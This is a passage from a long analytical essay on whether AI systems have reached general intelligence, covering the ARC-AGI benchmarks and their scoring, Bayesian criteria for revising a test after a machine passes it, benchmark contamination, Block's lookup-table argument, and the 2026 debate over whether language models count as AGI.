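Wrong forecasts about methods were more common. Hofstadter expected a chess champion to have general intelligence, and Levesque and colleagues expected their questions to defeat statistical methods. Both assumed that a machine with one ability would also have others. When a machine had the first ability but not the others, its success was weaker evidence of general intelligence than they had supposed, and they were right to say so. But people who have been wrong about what one task requires should be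 less confident when they say that the next task requires general intelligence.

There may have been more reversals than the record shows, because these are famous cases and anyone who quietly changed their mind left nothing to quote. Public attention certainly moved on each time. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson called the open problem P versus NP the new "Final Boss" of mathematics, though he added that he had always thought it deserved the position. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

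Tesler's Theorem is a poor general rule, though. McDermott and Lee gave the machines more credit after the machines won, and so did the mathematician Kit Yates after the Riemann proof. A week after the announcement, Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that he expected people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest mental endeavour.

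## What happened when AI reached the top of the ARC-AGI tests?

The standards set for ARC-AGI are much better documented than those for chess, Go and mathematics, most of which were passing remarks. François Chollet began this series of benchmarks in 2019 to measure general intelligence, which he defines, roughly, as efficiency at learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series and has repeatedly written down what would count as success and what it expected to be hard for AI. By November 2026 the best systems scored above 95% on all three versions.

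### From coloured grids to games without rules

A task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of pairs of coloured grids. One grid in each pair is a starting picture, and the other is the result of applying a hidden rule to it. A solver might work through a simple task like this:

1. Look at the demonstration pairs, of which there are usually about three. In the first, the starting grid might contain a large red rectangle and two small blue ones, while the result contains only the red one.
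2. Guess the rule. It could be "keep the largest shape" or "keep the red shape".
3. Check the guess against the other pairs. If the largest shape in the next pair is green and the result keeps it, the rule is about size.
4. Apply the rule to a new starting grid, choosing the size of the result and the colour of every cell. The solver gets two attempts.

The grids are at most 30 by 30, and each task has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the tasks require only basic ideas that children acquire by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%.

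ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format, but its tasks combined several rules or required the solver to work out what a shape stood for. The foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasises that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. They see a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They have to work out what these actions do and what counts as winning, then win a series of increasingly difficult levels.

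The scoring changed too. In the first two versions, the score is the share of tasks solved. In the third, it depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people:

Level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human figure for a level is 10 actions, an AI system that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a system can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure. A system with a total of 63% could therefore have won every game using about 26% more actions than people needed, so the total is not the share of games won.

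### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% on the first version of ARC-AGI by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. The best contest entry that year scored 55.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a genuine breakthrough, though an expensive one. The higher score cost about $4,560 per task, while a person would do a task for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training tasks.

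The table gives notable high scores. Those from June 2026 onwards come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harness for version 3.

| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computing | – | – |
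| November 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | – | 54% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
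| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

AI systems passed 85%, the threshold for ARC Prize's main award, sooner on each new version of the test. It took five years on the first, less than 15 months on the second, and just over five months on the third. Progress on the third was also abrupt. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than the models tested at launch, still scored below 1%.

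Some of the progress on the older versions probably came from familiarity with the format. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers without saying which colour each number stands for, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours in its reasoning. It had presumably seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that models were overfitting to the format, whether or not their developers intended this, but could not say how much this overfitting had helped.

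In December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the main prize for version 2 with a system that ran offline and scored 91.25% on hidden tasks, a result also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC Prize keeps those tasks away from commercial models, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, but extensive practice on similar puzzles could still explain part of the score.

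### Why Astra got two scores

The release of GPT-6 Astra prompted Brockman's remark about dating AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of hidden games.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so scores can be compared directly between companies. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write and loses the private reasoning behind the move. The score therefore indicates how well a model can manage with its own notes.

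The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. Astra's hidden reasoning carries over from one move to the next, and compaction shortens the history when it gets too long. The score with this harness indicates how well the model plays with its normal memory, but scores are harder to compare across companies because each company's memory features are different.

ARC Prize did not originally plan to report the second kind of score. Its policy at launch was to use no special harness for official results, because its researchers had seen that a harness could produce misleading scores. One that outside researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The improvement came more from what people had put into the harness than from any general ability of the model.

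In July, OpenAI objected that the official setup understated its model's performance. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could retain its reasoning and use compaction. Chollet's answer, as quoted by Noqta, was to prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every customer. By September, ARC Prize was reporting both scores.

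This distinction seems sensible because the human players could remember their earlier thoughts, and the adapter brings the test closer to their conditions. Memory seems to have been Astra's main difficulty. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Without the adapter, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and every run cost more.

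But ARC Prize also wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and no model had done so by early December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2. Which company is ahead, and whether any machine has matched people at these games, therefore depends on what one thinks a model should be allowed to remember.

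### Was Astra really more efficient than people?

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. For the baseline, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco. They had no special training and saw each game only once.

Only about ten of the five hundred people played each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, so it may depend on four or five people. It excludes players who got stuck, so Astra was compared with the more successful ones, which makes its result more impressive.

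ARC Prize's slogan that humans score 100% means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person could complete them all. The results for the 25 public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried one particular game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 people who tried another did. The hidden games may differ, and ARC Prize has described the public ones as easier in its technical paper but as harder in its testing policy. Still, a system that scores 100% is almost certainly much better at these games than an ordinary person.

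ARC Prize had also made the comparison slightly easier a few months before Astra. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player, because on at least one level a lucky early choice could determine the best result. This change and a higher cap on level scores together raised typical scores by only about half a percentage point.

A more serious problem is that the score counts only moves. A model can think for any length of time between them, and Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

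The score also leaves out everything a model learned before the test, which Chollet's definition is supposed to take into account. A model that had practised on a million similar games would have had far more relevant experience than a person seeing them for the first time. ARC Prize warned in its technical paper that developers could train on imitations of the test games, but its analysis of Astra did not discuss whether OpenAI had done so. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues more broadly that matching human efficiency does not show that a system has formed the same abstractions as people or revised its ideas in the same way.

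Some evidence suggests that Astra was learning each game as it played. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening a particular part. In a separate trial where it could write code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It began with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra might have learned to work like this by practising on other games, but that practice could not have taught it the rules of a game it had never seen.

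### What ARC Prize had predicted

ARC Prize had acknowledged the limits of its test before September. When o3 did well in 2024, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. It also predicted that the second version might hold o3 below 30%, while a smart person could score over 95%. A year later the best commercial model, much newer than o3, had reached only 37.6% on that version, so ARC Prize was right that it could still make puzzles much harder for AI than for people.

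It took the same position on the third version. By its own account, it said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra did so, it called the result a major milestone and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

ARC Prize was wrong about efficiency. It had thought that an AI system that won a game would probably need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. This was true of brute-force methods but not of the best models, which tended either to miss the point of a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. Hofstadter had expected a machine that was good enough at chess to have other human abilities as well. ARC Prize made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to be able to win games without being able to play them efficiently, when the two abilities arrived together.

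ARC Prize deserves credit for reporting this failure itself, but some of its earlier publicity was bolder than its cautious statements. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from the preview period in 2025, said that people could declare AGI once they had built a system that "matches the learning efficiency of humans". It said of the gap that the games revealed, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." ARC Prize released its human results in April 2026 with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

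Readers of those statements might reasonably have expected an announcement when the gap closed. ARC Prize can answer that its definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn, and that the games involve only a few. Doing well at the games could then be necessary for AGI but not enough, just as a pilot must pass an eyesight test but also has to know how to fly. Evidence at the time also suggested that Astra's lead was not general. Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that it ranked third on a broader index of AI benchmarks, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

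If this answer is right, though, a low score could show that AGI had not arrived, but no score could show that it had. While scores were low, ARC Prize emphasised the first point far more than the second.

### Can a series that keeps changing ever certify AGI?

ARC Prize gives several reasons for building more tests. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Hidden tasks can also leak over time, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. Releasing a new version roughly every year limits the effect of leaks. ARC Prize also wants to study abilities that the games do not involve, such as open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

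Critics can object that a series like this will never certify AGI, however well machines perform, if every pass leads to a harder test. The technical paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", and ARC Prize has produced a new version each time systems have closed the gap on the previous one.

The reply is that the series measures what AI still cannot do, and that it does have an end point. Chollet wrote in 2024 that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, each new version is an attempt to find such tasks, and the attempts will eventually fail.

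This reply answers the charge that the standard can never be met, but it makes late recognition almost unavoidable. Nobody can observe that it is impossible to create a task that is easy for people but hard for AI, only that designers have stopped finding one. If they searched from 2028 to 2030 without success, they might conclude in 2030 that the gap had closed, then run older models on all the known tasks to find out when. The date would also depend on how inventive the designers were and where they looked. For example, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is still easy for most people and hard for robots, but a series of on-screen puzzles would never include it.

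Suitable puzzles seem to be getting harder to find. People needed about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and five minutes in the second, and those who completed a game in the third took a median of about eight minutes. The two people who tried the first version's hidden tasks solved nearly all of them, whereas most human attempts at the third version's public games failed. Two people are too few for a careful comparison, and a game with many levels takes more work than one puzzle. But if designers can challenge AI only with tasks that many people also fail, the gap Chollet described has nearly closed, at least for this kind of problem.

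ARC-AGI-4 could make the stopping point harder to recognise. Most people can work out the rule behind a puzzle made of coloured rectangles, but far fewer can produce a new idea on demand. Unless ordinary people find the new tasks easy, a low AI score would not show that Chollet's gap between people and AI was still open, because people would be failing too.

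## When is it right to change a test that a machine has passed?

ARC Prize releases a harder test each time AI systems master the last one. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) offers two explanations for this kind of behaviour. People may be changing the definition of intelligence to keep machines out, or they may have learned something about intelligence that their earlier tests missed. Either would lead to a harder test after every pass, so we can't tell from the sequence of tests which explanation is right. It helps to ask how strong the evidence from the pass was, and whether critics have any reason to discount it other than that a machine passed.

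### Excuses made up afterwards

Suppose someone believes that no machine has general intelligence. When a machine wins at chess, they say that chess takes only calculation. When one holds a conversation, they say it is only imitating people, and when one proves a famous theorem, they say it has only searched through many arguments. Each reply may be reasonable, but if the belief is compatible with every possible result, it can't be used to predict what a machine will do.

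In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1973) accused Marxists of explaining their failed predictions with theories "cooked up after the event". They had predicted that workers would get poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society.

Scientists rescue theories all the time, and Lakatos did not object to this. If a planet strays from its expected path, a follower of Newton may suggest that an unknown planet is pulling on it and calculate where that planet must be. Astronomers can then look for it. This rescue is respectable because it makes a new prediction that could fail. As Allan explains in *Imre Lakatos*, to judge a theory by this standard we need to know its history, including whether its defenders saved it by making it rule out less.

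The same standard applies to people who explain away a machine's success. Saying "It memorised the answers" implies that the machine will do worse on new questions of the same kind, which anyone can test by writing some. The objection "It's only statistics" can't be tested until the speaker names something that statistics can't do.

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) criticises the physicist Roger Penrose for a similar change of standard. Penrose had argued that human mathematicians can see that their own rules of reasoning are consistent and that computers cannot. A computer could at least give the same answers, but Penrose replied that it might not understand them. Aaronson objects that this replaces a public test with "murkier internal criteria". People who care mainly about what happens inside a machine should say so before they propose a test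 of its answers.

### How much a pass is worth

The defence of changing a test is that a machine's success can reveal that the test never required general intelligence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

Posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass given general) ÷ P(pass given not general)

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the machine is generally intelligent, and the posterior odds are the odds after it passes. P(pass given general) is the probability that a generally intelligent machine would pass, and P(pass given not general) is the probability that a machine that is not generally intelligent would. A pass is strong evidence of general intelligence if the first probability is much larger than the second, and hardly any evidence if they are about equal.

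Suppose a computer is about to play the world chess champion, and there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that it is generally intelligent. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Believing that great chess takes broad understanding | Knowing that fast search is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(win given general) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(win given not general) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| First divided by second | 16 | 0.89 |
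| Chance that a winner is generally intelligent | 64% | 9% |

Both columns use the same definition of general intelligence and the same chess win. They differ only in what people know about machines that lack general intelligence. In the second column, a win is even slight evidence against general intelligence, because a machine built only for chess is more likely to win than one that can do a bit of everything.

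Whether it is right to change the test depends on the evidence for the 0.9. For Deep Blue there was good independent evidence, since its programmers could explain how it chose its moves and it could do nothing else. But a critic who argues, "This machine isn't intelligent and it won, so unintelligent machines can win," is assuming the conclusion. Anyone who argued this way after every pass would always end up with two roughly equal probabilities, so no result could change their mind.

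Critics should also learn from their own mistakes. Someone who gave unintelligent machines a 5% chance of passing a chess test, and then several others, and was wrong each time, ought to name a higher figure for the next test. If that figure were 50%, a pass would multiply the odds that the machine is intelligent by only 1.6. This scepticism is honest because the critic has said in advance that a pass would not mean much.

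### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Passing a test is sufficient for general intelligence if only generally intelligent systems can pass it, so a single pass shows that a system is generally intelligent. Passing is necessary if every generally intelligent system can pass, in which case a single failure shows that a system is not generally intelligent. Turing meant passing his game to be sufficient but not necessary, as McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

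Passing a real test is rarely strictly necessary or sufficient for general intelligence, but it is often nearly necessary. Suppose that 99% of generally intelligent systems would pass a test, and so would 90% of other systems. A pass would multiply the odds of general intelligence by only 1.1, while a failure would cut them to a tenth. It can therefore be consistent to treat low scores as important and high scores as unimportant, as ARC Prize does, if generally intelligent systems almost never fail the test.

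That defence isn't available for chess, because nearly all humans would lose to the world champion. Using the numbers in the second column of the table, a loss would double the odds that the computer was generally intelligent (0.2 ÷ 0.1). People who stopped taking chess seriously after Deep Blue won should also stop citing the decades in which computers lost.

### Construct validity and training on the test

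Ideally, researchers would establish a test's construct validity (that it measures what it is supposed to) before any machine passes it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing them gave any evidence of validity, 32.4% compared the models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

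A benchmark can be flawed even when its answer key is correct. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition that some benchmarks reuse, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. As Bean and colleagues note, a good score on it does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers. This criticism is valid even if somebody first makes it after a model has done well.

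A common problem is contamination, where a model's training data include material from the test. Deleting exact copies of the questions doesn't solve it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions may remain and lead a model to the right answer.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, although its developers had tried hard to remove them. The researchers then deliberately trained models on reworded questions. Scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, but scores on a similar comparison benchmark did not move, so the models had become better at MuSR without becoming better at reasoning. When the researchers did the same with a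 programming benchmark, scores on a second programming benchmark rose too, so practising for a test can also teach a broader skill. They recommend always reporting a comparison benchmark, which would help to show whether a higher score reflects a broader skill or only practice on the test.

### Many tests passed by one system

The defence becomes much weaker when one system passes many different tests. Suppose a generally intelligent system has an 80% chance of passing a certain test and any other system has a 40% chance. A pass doubles the odds that a system is generally intelligent, which raises a 10% chance to only 18%. But if the same system passes ten such tests, and nothing links the results except whether it is generally intelligent, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024 and the chance goes from 10% to 99%.

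A critic can still offer a specialised explanation for each pass, but all ten explanations have to be true of the same system. Fast search explained why Deep Blue won at chess, but it would not have been a sufficient explanation if Deep Blue had also written good legal briefs.

The critic's best option is to find one explanation that covers all ten results. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developers trained the system on close copies of every test, in which case it would pass them all whether or not it was generally intelligent. The ten passes would then multiply the odds of general intelligence by only about 3, instead of 1,024, bringing its probability to about 25%. A small suspicion of a shared cause therefore matters more than several extra tests. Testers can reduce that suspicion by writing new questions after the system's training has ended, which is usually more useful than adding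 another old benchmark.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that standard statistical methods for finding the abilities behind benchmark scores tend to produce one dominant factor, which seems to be little more than the size of the model. This further link between tests is a good reason not to count ten benchmarks as ten separate pieces of evidence, but it isn't a reason to dismiss them, because size is not a trick like memorising the answers. If enlarging a model improves it at almost everything, that may be how a model becomes general.

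Someone who has rejected ten passes by one system for ten unrelated reasons has relied too heavily on the defence, even if each reason would have been plausible alone.

### The lookup-table argument

Some philosophers think that no number of passes could be enough. In 1981 Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that would work like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
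2. They keep the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might base these replies on what a particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
3. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line.
4. After each further sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far, and again types the next line.

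This machine could pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until people find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

In February 2026, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the argument against the four academics who had written in *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence. They had started from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Maudlin replied that a large enough lookup table could do any task that involves typing, and nobody would call it intelligent. His reply appeared in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and Leiter Reports (2026) carried a copy.

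The usual answer is that nobody could build the table. Block himself estimated that it would need about 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation a table of a given size could cover. Ordinary speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, and each bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table must double in size about 17 times for each second of talk. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would run out after 5.6 seconds. One that filled the observable universe, at a far higher density than anyone thinks possible, would last 37 seconds.

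Block and Maudlin reply that the table only has to be possible in principle. Maudlin calls its size "true but beside the point". He is right if the question is what "general intelligence" means, because the table shows that it can't just mean giving the right answers. But people judging a real machine need to know how likely an unintelligent machine is to pass, and a table that nobody can build adds nothing to that probability. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what he and the four academics disagree about.

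According to Aaronson, some defenders of machine intelligence argue that a program small enough to build could pass the test only if it contained abstract concepts and could learn and reason. He finds this argument interesting but does not commit himself to it. The claim seems too strong, because a small program can do well with simple tricks if the questions are predictable.

In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) imagines drawing 1,000 conversations at random from all possible conversations. A machine that could handle only half of all conversations would have less than about one chance in 10^27 of handling three-quarters of the sample. But real interrogators don't choose conversations at random. Those in Jones and Bergen's experiment mostly made small talk, and a machine can be good at small talk but bad at nearly everything else.

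The table has also led to an argument about moving the goalposts. One could protect the Turing test by adding the condition that a machine must not rely on an impossibly large memory. Block calls such conditions ad hoc, since the next counterexample might require another one. Shieber answers that the condition only states precisely what bothered people about the table, that it had memorised its replies. McDermott doubts that the table is so clearly unintelligent. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, they could in principle convert it into a table automatically, and he thinks that anyone who credited the model with intelligence should credit the table too.

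Maudlin has a better argument that does not depend on the table. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit by looking at it, but they should be more careful once they learn that many people are making imitations. Similarly, a fluent conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a system that engineers built to produce humanlike text. In Bayesian terms, such a system is more likely than a stranger on the telephone to pass if it lacks general intelligence. This seems right about conversation, but it has less force when there was no human answer to imitate, as when a machine solves a problem that no person had solved.

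### A checklist for changing a test

A legitimate revision should meet three conditions:

1. **Independent flaw.** Critics can state what is wrong with the old test without mentioning who passed it. "The answers were in the training data" qualifies, but "a machine did it" does not.
2. **Same test for humans.** Critics would give the new test to people and accept the results. People are the one agreed example of general intelligence, so a test that most of them fail can't be a necessary condition for it.
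3. **Pass condition fixed in advance.** Critics say what would count as success before any machine takes the new test.

Changing a test is at least even-handed when people apply the change to themselves too, as they have sometimes done. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), arithmetic was once prominent in human intelligence tests, but the spread of calculating machines helped to reduce its role.

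The revision of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, meets all three conditions. Its designers wanted to measure multi-step reasoning. Models' scores rose over the years, and researchers who suspected contamination wrote new problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that scores dropped significantly on the new problems. The suspected flaw did not depend on whether the test-taker was a machine, a pupil who could solve the old problems could solve the new ones, and a pass still meant getting the right answer. The critics had also made a prediction that could have failed, as Lakatos recommended, because models that had learned to solve such problems would have kept their scores.

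Requiring a generally intelligent system to have a body is a more suspect revision. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, the four academics call this a bias that seems to be "wielded only against AI". They point out that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

The demand can meet the first condition, because there is a possible reason for it that doesn't mention machines. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, suggests that the real requirement is to adapt to feedback from one's surroundings. The demand does worse on the second condition, because nobody doubts a paralysed person's general intelligence. Conner rightly objects that Hawking had a body, but people did not judge his intelligence by what he could do with it. As the academics describe it, the demand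 also fails the third condition, because it doesn't specify what a machine with a body would have to do.

Critics could fix the test by no longer requiring a body and testing for what Conner describes instead. For example, they could require a system to learn from the results of its own actions in an unfamiliar place, with a set task and a fixed number of attempts. People could take that test too, and a machine without limbs might pass.

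### Lowering the standard

People also lower standards, and the same checklist applies when they do. Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, accuses the four academics of something like this, because they define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do and then set aside the ones that involve controlling a body. Some companies have also adopted easier definitions of AGI.

The Loebner Prize made the Turing test easier by restricting what judges and programs could talk about. Legg and Hutter say in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that this is not good enough. A narrower conversation helps an unintelligent program far more than an intelligent one. Block similarly says his table would be much smaller if everyone had to use Basic English, a simplified form with only 850 words. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the restriction raises an intelligent program's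 chance of passing from 80% to 95% and an unintelligent one's from 10% to 70%. A pass would then multiply the odds of intelligence by about 1.4 instead of 8.

Lowering a standard can be right if the old one excluded systems that should have passed. A reasoning test that uses only pictures would fail a blind person who reasons well, and offering the same puzzles in words would fix this without making the reasoning easier. But a company that finds such a flaw only after its own model has narrowly failed deserves the same suspicion as a critic who finds a flaw only after a machine has passed.

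## Do the AI systems of 2026 already count as AGI?

AGI had arrived by 2023 under the loosest definitions, but still had not arrived in December 2026 under the strictest. People who believe it is here usually argue either that "general" just means broad, which language models are, or that we should judge machines by what they do, as we judge other people.

### The argument from breadth

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig asked how many different things the models of 2023 could do, and largely set aside how well they did them. Earlier AI systems did only what their engineers had planned. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments. Training a system on several tasks did not make it general, because people had still chosen the tasks. ChatGPT and its rivals could discuss almost anything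 people had written about online, in dozens of languages, and could also summarise, translate, write stories or deal with customers.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasised in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from its instructions without further training. One of their example prompts defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, then asks for some. A model can use the definition to find "give" and "take" even if the word is new to it. Any task people can describe therefore becomes possible, including tasks the designers never thought of. Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it leads to much broader abilities. Musser notes that language is more separate from other abilities in humans, since brain damage can destroy it and leave a person's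 mathematics and chess intact.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because of the range of things it could do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models of 2023 were likewise the first AGIs, and predicted that most people would recognise this only decades later.

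The comparison is too generous to the models, because a slow general-purpose computer with enough memory eventually gets the same answers as a fast one, while a language model of 2023 would still have invented court cases if given more time. The essay acknowledges this flaw. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also said that the models performed "competently" at nearly any information task that people can describe in words and score, which again raises the question of how well a system must perform to count as AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's grid of levels, cites their essay as an example of the boldest opinion at the time but places such models only at "Emerging AGI".

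The essay attributes other people's reluctance to accept that AGI had arrived to doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special and worry about the economy. Only the doubts about the tests bear directly on whether it had arrived, since someone who fears losing their job can still be right that a chatbot isn't AGI. The critics' replies weren't always better. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had apparently expected, in the 1960s, to solve computer vision in a summer. Minsky's mistake is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing systems that anyone could already try.

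If AGI means breadth alone, the essay was right. But most people who use the term also mean that the system is good at what it does, and the essay showed only breadth.

### The argument from behaviour

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that language models had met the other half too. The four, whose views on the Turing test and on bodies came up earlier, work in philosophy, machine learning and linguistics at the University of California, San Diego. According to Johnson, they require breadth, meaning abilities in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

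They then reject several requirements that they think people impose only on machines. In their view, a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass humans. No individual person is perfect or knows everything, so demanding either of a machine means asking for superintelligence. Chen's conclusion is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

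Chen and colleagues base their positive case on how people judge each other. In passages quoted by Daily Nous, they say that people infer understanding from conversation, behaviour and problem solving, rather than by looking inside each other's heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They argue that the best models already do well at the level of human experts, citing gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The only tier above that is revolutionary discovery, which very few humans achieve. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think there are clear cases on each side, such as a person and a pocket calculator.

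This argument is stronger than the one from 2023 because the models have to perform tasks well. Its weak point is the inference from a test result to other abilities. When a person passes a law exam, we can assume a lot about what else they can do, because we know what people who pass law exams are like. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded that this doesn't carry over to a model that developers have tuned to the exam. It is fair to apply the same standard to people and machines, but the same score can be weaker evidence about a machine. Chen and colleagues can answer that one system has now passed many different tests, which is much harder to explain away than a single pass.

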